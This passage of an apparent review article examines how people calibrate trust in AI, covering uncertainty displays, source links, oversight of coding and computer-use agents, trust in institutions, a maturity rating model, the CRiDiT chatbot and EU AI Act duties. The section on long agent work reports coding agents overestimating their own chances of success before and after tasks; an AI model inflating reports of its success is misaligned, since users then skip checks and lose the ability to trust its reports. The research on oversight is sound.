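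Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no significant difference. Compared with showing no examples, disclosing the limitations affected ratings of individual cases, but the difference was significant for only some of the performance measures. The paper calls this effect reliable in its abstract but inconsistent in its discussion. Overall trust in the system, measured by questionnaire at the end, did not differ once the researchers adjusted for participants' general willingness to trust and other background differences.

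Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of 15 cases a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, while the introduction explained about 3%. However, much of the 31% may come from how the researchers measured calibration. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, people whose set had an AI accuracy of 70% would appear perfectly calibrated, and people whose set had an accuracy of 50% would appear to trust the AI too much. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

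Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not find out which predictions were right. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, where people found out the outcome after every round, most learned to use the scores. Ventura's participants also made no diagnoses, so the study can't show whether the warning would have changed anyone's decision.

### Sources, contradictions and clarifying questions

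Links to sources make answers easier to check because users don't have to find the evidence themselves. According to Zheng and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations can increase reliance, while sources can help people reject more wrong answers. Explanations and sources also both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Contradictions on the screen can be even easier to check. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its own source. Six people found the first error, and only one found the second, which required opening the source. Since most people missed both errors, designers can't count on users to notice an inconsistency unless something marks it.

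In real conversations, many chatbot answers mention evidence without giving users a way to inspect it. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of chatbot answers with checkable claims or recommendations referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved, and the method for detecting references to authority made mistakes. After a rough correction for those mistakes, such references were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

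Expressions of uncertainty made little difference to what users did next. If 10 users would normally ask for support for every 100 who accepted an answer, about 11 would do so when the answer expressed uncertainty. The task seemed to matter more. On technical questions, users asked for support more often but objected directly less often when the answer expressed uncertainty. The topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer, although neither predicted them well.

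Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers they gave a relevant reply to. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because a programmer can run a suggestion and see it fail, while an error in an essay may go unnoticed. The records are observational, so they can't show whether adding a hedge or a link to an answer would have changed the user's reply.

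Features that improve a chatbot's answers can discourage users from checking them. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. They then spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the chatbot's answer, compared with 81 seconds for the other participants, and accepted more answers unchanged, both right ones (76% against 61%) and wrong ones (52% against 39%). General trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Villavicencio and colleagues saw a similar drop in checking with their step-by-step diagram of uncertainty.

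People were more likely to miss an error on a subject the chatbot had asked them about. They accepted 60% of the answers with such an error, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. The faulty paragraph still matched the preference they had just expressed, which may have made it look right. An assistant that has asked a user about installation could therefore show her original deadline next to its installation plan.

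### Work too long to check line by line

AI agents carry out many steps on their own, so checking their work can take much longer than reading a single answer. They are also poor at estimating their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents based on GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of their tasks, those based on Gemini 3 Pro on 22%, and those based on Claude Opus 4.5 on 27%. All of them overestimated their chances, both before and after the work.

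An inflated estimate of success can lead a user to skip a worthwhile check. Suppose the programmer's agent reports a 78% chance of success when its true success rate is 35%, and a check takes 20 minutes. Using the other figures from the earlier example, she would expect checking to save 10.6 minutes on average, which is less than the check takes, so she skips it. At the true success rate, checking would save an average of 31.2 minutes.

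Users' confidence in their own checks is also an unreliable guide. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected scientists' accounts of using AI-written code. The scientists mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. Their confidence in their evaluation was not reliably linked to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task.

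*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested this kind of oversight with 36 participants using a programming agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. In terms of the inequality, they spent effort on checks that caught few errors.

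Showing more of an agent's process has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a computer. With a long record of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

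*Rasoi* (2026) tested a tool that shows developers a visual comparison of their code's structure before and after an agent changes it. Ten of the 12 participants agreed that the tool made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, and only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. That could be a good result for a checking tool, but these are participants' opinions, and in the computer-use study confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

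An agent could instead say when it is unsure what the user wants. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tested this in a puzzle that 210 people worked on with an AI partner. Hedges affected how confident the AI seemed and what people decided. But hedges based on the model's own uncertainty estimates often appeared in the wrong places, so they could do more harm than good. The models also rarely asked for clarification when an instruction was vague.

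*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says it is still an open question which displays of an agent's uncertainty ordinary users can understand and act on. It suggests testing whether figures based on an agent's measured consistency and predictability calibrate users' trust better than the agent's own statements of confidence. Any such test would need longer tasks than those in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), where 17 developers gave their agents fairly small jobs that they could review afterwards without having to watch the agents work.

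## Trust in the organisations and rules around a system

Many people affected by an AI system never see its output, so they cannot check it. For example, a patient whose scan was marked "benign, 73% confident" by software hears the result from her physician. She relies on the physician to interpret the score, the hospital to buy suitable software, the developer to test it honestly and a regulator to examine the tests. If the result is wrong, she also relies on someone to admit the mistake and put it right. In a socio-technical framework, trust means trust in this whole arrangement.

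How an organisation handles mistakes can matter more than how often its software makes them. Suppose two benefits offices use the same program to flag suspicious claims. At each office, it wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants, whose payments then stop. A clerk at the first office corrects these mistakes in a week, while an appeal at the second takes a year. An honest claimant therefore loses an average of 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 weeks of payments at the first office and 0.02 × 52 = 1.04 weeks at the second. Claimants have good reason to trust the second office less, but the program's confidence scores would not reflect how long each office takes to correct mistakes.

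### Trust as a moral relationship

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, criticise the idea that trustworthiness is a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. We can set out their argument in four steps:

1. To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to them, and to expect honesty, good will and responsibility from them as well as competence.
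2. Software can't take on these obligations, but the people who develop, deploy and regulate it can.
3. Anyone who uses the software therefore has an indirect relationship with those people.
4. Trust in AI is really trust in these relationships, so whether it is deserved depends on how those people behave, including after a mistake.

Mayer and colleagues' earlier model of trust at work included benevolence and integrity. Amugongo and colleagues cite an argument by Durán and Pozzi that trust needs moral commitment as well as reliability. They object that a framework by Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey, which builds on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account of trust, treats trust as running one way, from the user to the system. Amugongo and colleagues base their own account on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others, so both sides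 have duties.

The second step resembles Lee and See's point that a machine's designers have intentions even if the machine has none. The fourth step needs a qualification, because honest and caring staff can still buy software that misses cancers. Amugongo and colleagues consider legality and technical reliability essential but not enough.

Their account also explains why distrust can be rational even when a system complies with formal principles. They cite earlier research on people who distrust AI because of their experiences of surveillance, discrimination or exclusion. Suppose a benefits office ignored a claimant's last two appeals, and she now hears that its new program has passed a fairness audit. The audit covered the program's errors but not whether anyone will answer her next appeal, so she still has good evidence for her distrust.

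Rational distrust can still lead to a bad decision. In the terms Baltes and colleagues use for trust, a patient's distrust of a hospital may be justified by how it treated her family, but not well-grounded if its scans are now accurate. If she refuses a scan, she could miss an early diagnosis. A more persuasive display would not address the cause of her distrust. The hospital would have to change how it treats people like her and give her a way to see that it has changed.

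Amugongo and colleagues propose four principles: benefit to the whole community, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means explaining a system's goals and the reasons for its design. They apply them to a hypothetical tool that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists would help choose the tool's data and define success, for example as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer waits for treatment. After launch, doctors would see its failure rates on a dashboard, and the hospital could restore an earlier version if an update made the tool worse. If a bad recommendation harmed a patient, the team responsible would have to acknowledge the failure, investigate it and repair the damage.

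The paper reports no test of this plan in a hospital, and its authors acknowledge that they offer no way to measure whether trust has improved.

### A maturity rating for one task

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model is easier for organisations to fill in. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues developed it mainly at Sandia and Los Alamos, two US national laboratories, and describe it in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025). An expert who knows the system rates it for a particular task on five dimensions. Each dimension has four levels, 1 (not addressed), 2 (basic), 3 (systematic) and 4 (comprehensive), and a system must meet all of a level's criteria to reach that level.

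The paper rates two systems. One is ChatGPT with GPT-4, now long superseded, answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who monitors compliance with nonproliferation agreements. The other is a set of PhaseNet models, neural networks that detect earthquake signals in ground sensor readings, applied to data from Italy.

| Dimension | Level 2 includes | Level 4 includes | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
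|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Known results on a similar task | Known sources of uncertainty, and measured results for users | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | At least one measurement of each | Measurements of all known relevant kinds | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Users can roughly infer how it works | Users understand it accurately | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Some protections that users can't verify | Protection against sophisticated misuse, with trusted parties handling threats | 2 | 1 |
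| Usability | A basic interface and some guidance | An interface that adapts to each user | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT gets a 2 for performance because its published results covered general science, not nuclear science, and it gave no measure of uncertainty. Its protections against misuse were good enough for level 3, but it gets a 2 for safety and security because the analyst's questions go to an outside company and the training data are private. PhaseNet gets a 3 for performance because researchers had tested it on the right task and estimated its uncertainty. They could expect it to find 80% of the real signals, give or take five percentage points. Its training data are public, which meets a level 3 criterion, but it gets a 1 for safety and security because it has no safeguards for users.

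A high performance rating means that people know how well the system works, not that it works well. A diagnostic tool that is right only 55% of the time could still reach level 4 for performance if researchers had thoroughly established that accuracy. Knowing this would help a physician calibrate her trust, provided she saw the accuracy figure as well as the rating.

The ratings also depend on the expert's judgement, and Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are subjective. For bias and robustness, the chart for ChatGPT lists warnings to users and seventh place on a public leaderboard. Neither measures bias, although the text also cites earlier studies. The criteria don't cover appeals or compensation, so two benefits offices that handle mistakes very differently could give the same program the same rating.

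Steinmetz and colleagues say they have found the model very useful in conversations about trust. They report no experiment testing whether people who see the ratings accept more correct outputs or fewer incorrect ones.

### Adjusting trust during use

A rating made before launch can go out of date when the software or the cases change. In *CRiDiT* (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust), Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tries to detect and correct misplaced trust during a conversation.

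The system keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1. One, *M*, represents how trustworthy the chatbot is. It comes from a theory of evidence that divides belief among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided", and counts half of the undecided share:

$$M = m(\text{trustworthy}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m(\text{undecided}).$$

At the start, the shares are 0.85 for trustworthy and 0.15 for undecided, so *M* is 0.925. This matches the language model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The other estimate, *H*, represents the user's trust. It starts from a questionnaire and then combines the user's ratings with whether they accepted each answer. Acceptance has a weight of 0.845 and the ratings 0.155, so *H* mostly measures reliance.

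The system then calculates the gap,

$$\Delta = H - M.$$

If the gap is above a threshold, the system labels the user as over-trusting and displays "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If the gap is equally far below zero, the system labels the user as under-trusting and displays a message encouraging them to rely on the chatbot. Each label also determines the kind of extra instruction given to the language model, such as to correct an answer or explain its limits.

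Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. Without telling the participants, researchers added flaws to some answers and prompted the model to correct or explain others. The researchers also judged how serious each event was, and those judgements determined the changes in *M*. The table follows one person without legal training through a legal task, where the threshold was 0.06.

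| Event | User's trust (*H*) | Chatbot's trustworthiness (*M*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| Researchers add a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| User's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| Researchers add a second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| User has rated the flawed answer | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| Researchers prompt a correction | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |

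This user seems to have noticed the second flaw, but that was not typical. *H* didn't change in 16 of 25 such events. The warning to verify the output also did little. When users were over-trusting and saw only the warning, *H* stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps.

Corrections narrowed the gap on all six occasions when users were over-trusting, while explanations that added background information did so on one of four. However, a correction raised *M* by design. On three of those six occasions *H* rose too, so the gap narrowed because the chatbot's estimate improved by more, not because the user became more careful. Users benefit from a corrected answer, but the narrower gap doesn't show that they learned when to doubt the chatbot.

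The study also exposed problems with the starting point and thresholds. All 15 sessions began with the user labelled as under-trusting, because the questionnaires gave values of *H* between 0.540 and 0.746 and *M* always started at 0.925. The message for that label was "The system performs well in general. You can rely on it to improve efficiency." So the design called for reassuring users about legal or financial advice on the basis of a general knowledge test.

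The researchers set the strictest threshold for legal tasks because mistakes there seemed most serious. But when they applied their thresholds to the recorded data, legal users crossed them least often, on 64% of steps, compared with 82% for financial tasks and 72% across all three tasks. Such frequent alerts would give users little help in deciding which answers to check.

Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of their design and do not claim that it improved anyone's trust calibration. The researchers chose when to intervene, and the study had no comparison group without the system. So neither this paper nor the one on the maturity model provides evidence that its framework makes users' reliance more appropriate.

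### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide high-risk AI systems and organisations that deploy them. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for these systems must cover their accuracy, limitations and risks, and the measures for human oversight.

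Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

These duties leave designers a lot of freedom, and the Act doesn't require a confidence score for each output. An accuracy figure in the instructions describes performance over many cases. It may help the hospital choose software, but it doesn't show whether the physician should doubt the software's reading of a particular scan. The instructions are written for the hospital, so the patient may never see them.

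Making people aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, telling people about the AI's weaknesses had small and inconsistent effects on their trust, and the warnings in *CRiDiT* rarely changed users' estimated trust. A provider who responds to the duty by adding a paragraph to the manual is unlikely to change what a busy physician does. It would probably help her more to have time to check the AI's output and the authority to disagree with it.

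None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the legislators' stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities.

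| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit checks and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by certain EU safety laws, and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The physician's software would fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device. Legal 500 notes that systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an older product that never had to meet these requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as their deadline.

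The amendment also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but they now have to take measures to support its development, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

### Untested frameworks, badges and blame

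Critics can object that a framework covering users, developers, institutions and culture is too broad to test, because if trust doesn't improve, its supporters can always say that some part was missing. Amugongo and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that Ubuntu is too vague to be practical, by turning it into steps for each stage of development. This makes the framework easier to follow, but they still don't say what result would count against it.

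Researchers could still test its parts. They could tell half the participants that appeals take a week and the other half that appeals take a year, then compare how much each group trusts the same program. For the maturity model, they could randomly show or hide the ratings and measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Steinmetz and colleagues could reply that they also designed the model to help developers set requirements and plan research, so changing users' behaviour isn't the only measure of its value.

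A company might also advertise a maturity rating such as "level 3" without mentioning the task or the dimension, and customers could take it to mean that the system is accurate. Averaging the five ratings would make this worse, because ChatGPT would score higher than PhaseNet (2.0 versus 1.6) even though PhaseNet's performance on its task was better understood.

The model partly protects against this by tying each rating to a task, keeping the dimensions separate and letting the expert list the evidence beside each level. But it doesn't require the expert to be independent of the developer. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues use "trust junk" to mean design choices that raise trust without any meaningful connection to the underlying model or its data, such as putting a respected organisation's logo on a chart. A "level 3" rating given without evidence by the company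 selling the product would be very similar.

A displayed warning can shift blame to the user. Suppose a hospital puts "verify this result" on all 100 scans that a physician reads in a day but gives her no extra time. If a proper second look takes five minutes per scan, checking them all would take more than eight hours. If she then misses a cancer, the hospital can say it warned her. Amugongo and colleagues raise a related concern, that talk of trustworthy technology can obscure the responsibility of the people and institutions behind it.

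The physician would know less without the warning, so it would be better to make the warning something she can act on. If the software marked only the 12 least certain scans, she would need an hour to review them, which the hospital could put in her schedule. The hospital could also record who is responsible for investigating an error and contacting the patient.

### Who chooses the display

The developer usually chooses what a display shows, sometimes with the customer, and may lose business by being candid. Low confidence scores reduced trust in the study of breast cancer care, and the phrase "I'm not sure" made Kim and colleagues' participants less willing to use the system. A company that judged its designs by trust or usage would have dropped both displays.

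In an experiment with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, Wall and colleagues found that people placed the most trust in charts with a single forecast and no uncertainty, or with a 95% interval. These charts were also the least likely to help people predict the trend correctly. When the researchers relabelled the same interval as 25%, 50% or 99%, people didn't adjust their trust in proportion. Trust and accuracy were both fairly high when the chart showed six to nine separate forecasts, so developers can sometimes be open about uncertainty without losing users' trust.

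Designers may also be tempted to use empty explanations. Wall and colleagues cite research in which explanations with no additional information raised trust as much as real ones did. They also point out that misleading designs often come from ignorance rather than bad intent. For example, a designer may choose a simple chart because users like it.

Developers also have a reason to be candid, because a confident mistake can reduce users' trust in them. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, learning whether an answer was right lowered people's trust more when the answer had been marked as high-confidence. But this incentive works only if users find out about mistakes, and the physician may not learn about a missed cancer for years.

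Fear of blame gives companies a different incentive, to put a general warning on everything. Confident answers attract users, and a notice that the system makes mistakes gives the company a defence when an answer is wrong, so a company can gain from combining the two. Neither the confident answers nor the notice helps users decide which answers to check.

A hospital could reduce the developer's influence by specifying the display in its contract and checking the scores against its own labelled scans. But the hospital also has an interest in the design, because it saves money when physicians accept results quickly. The patient has the most to lose from an error shown with high confidence and usually has no say in the design. Amugongo and colleagues propose that patients and clinicians decide together what counts as a reasonable explanation of a recommendation.
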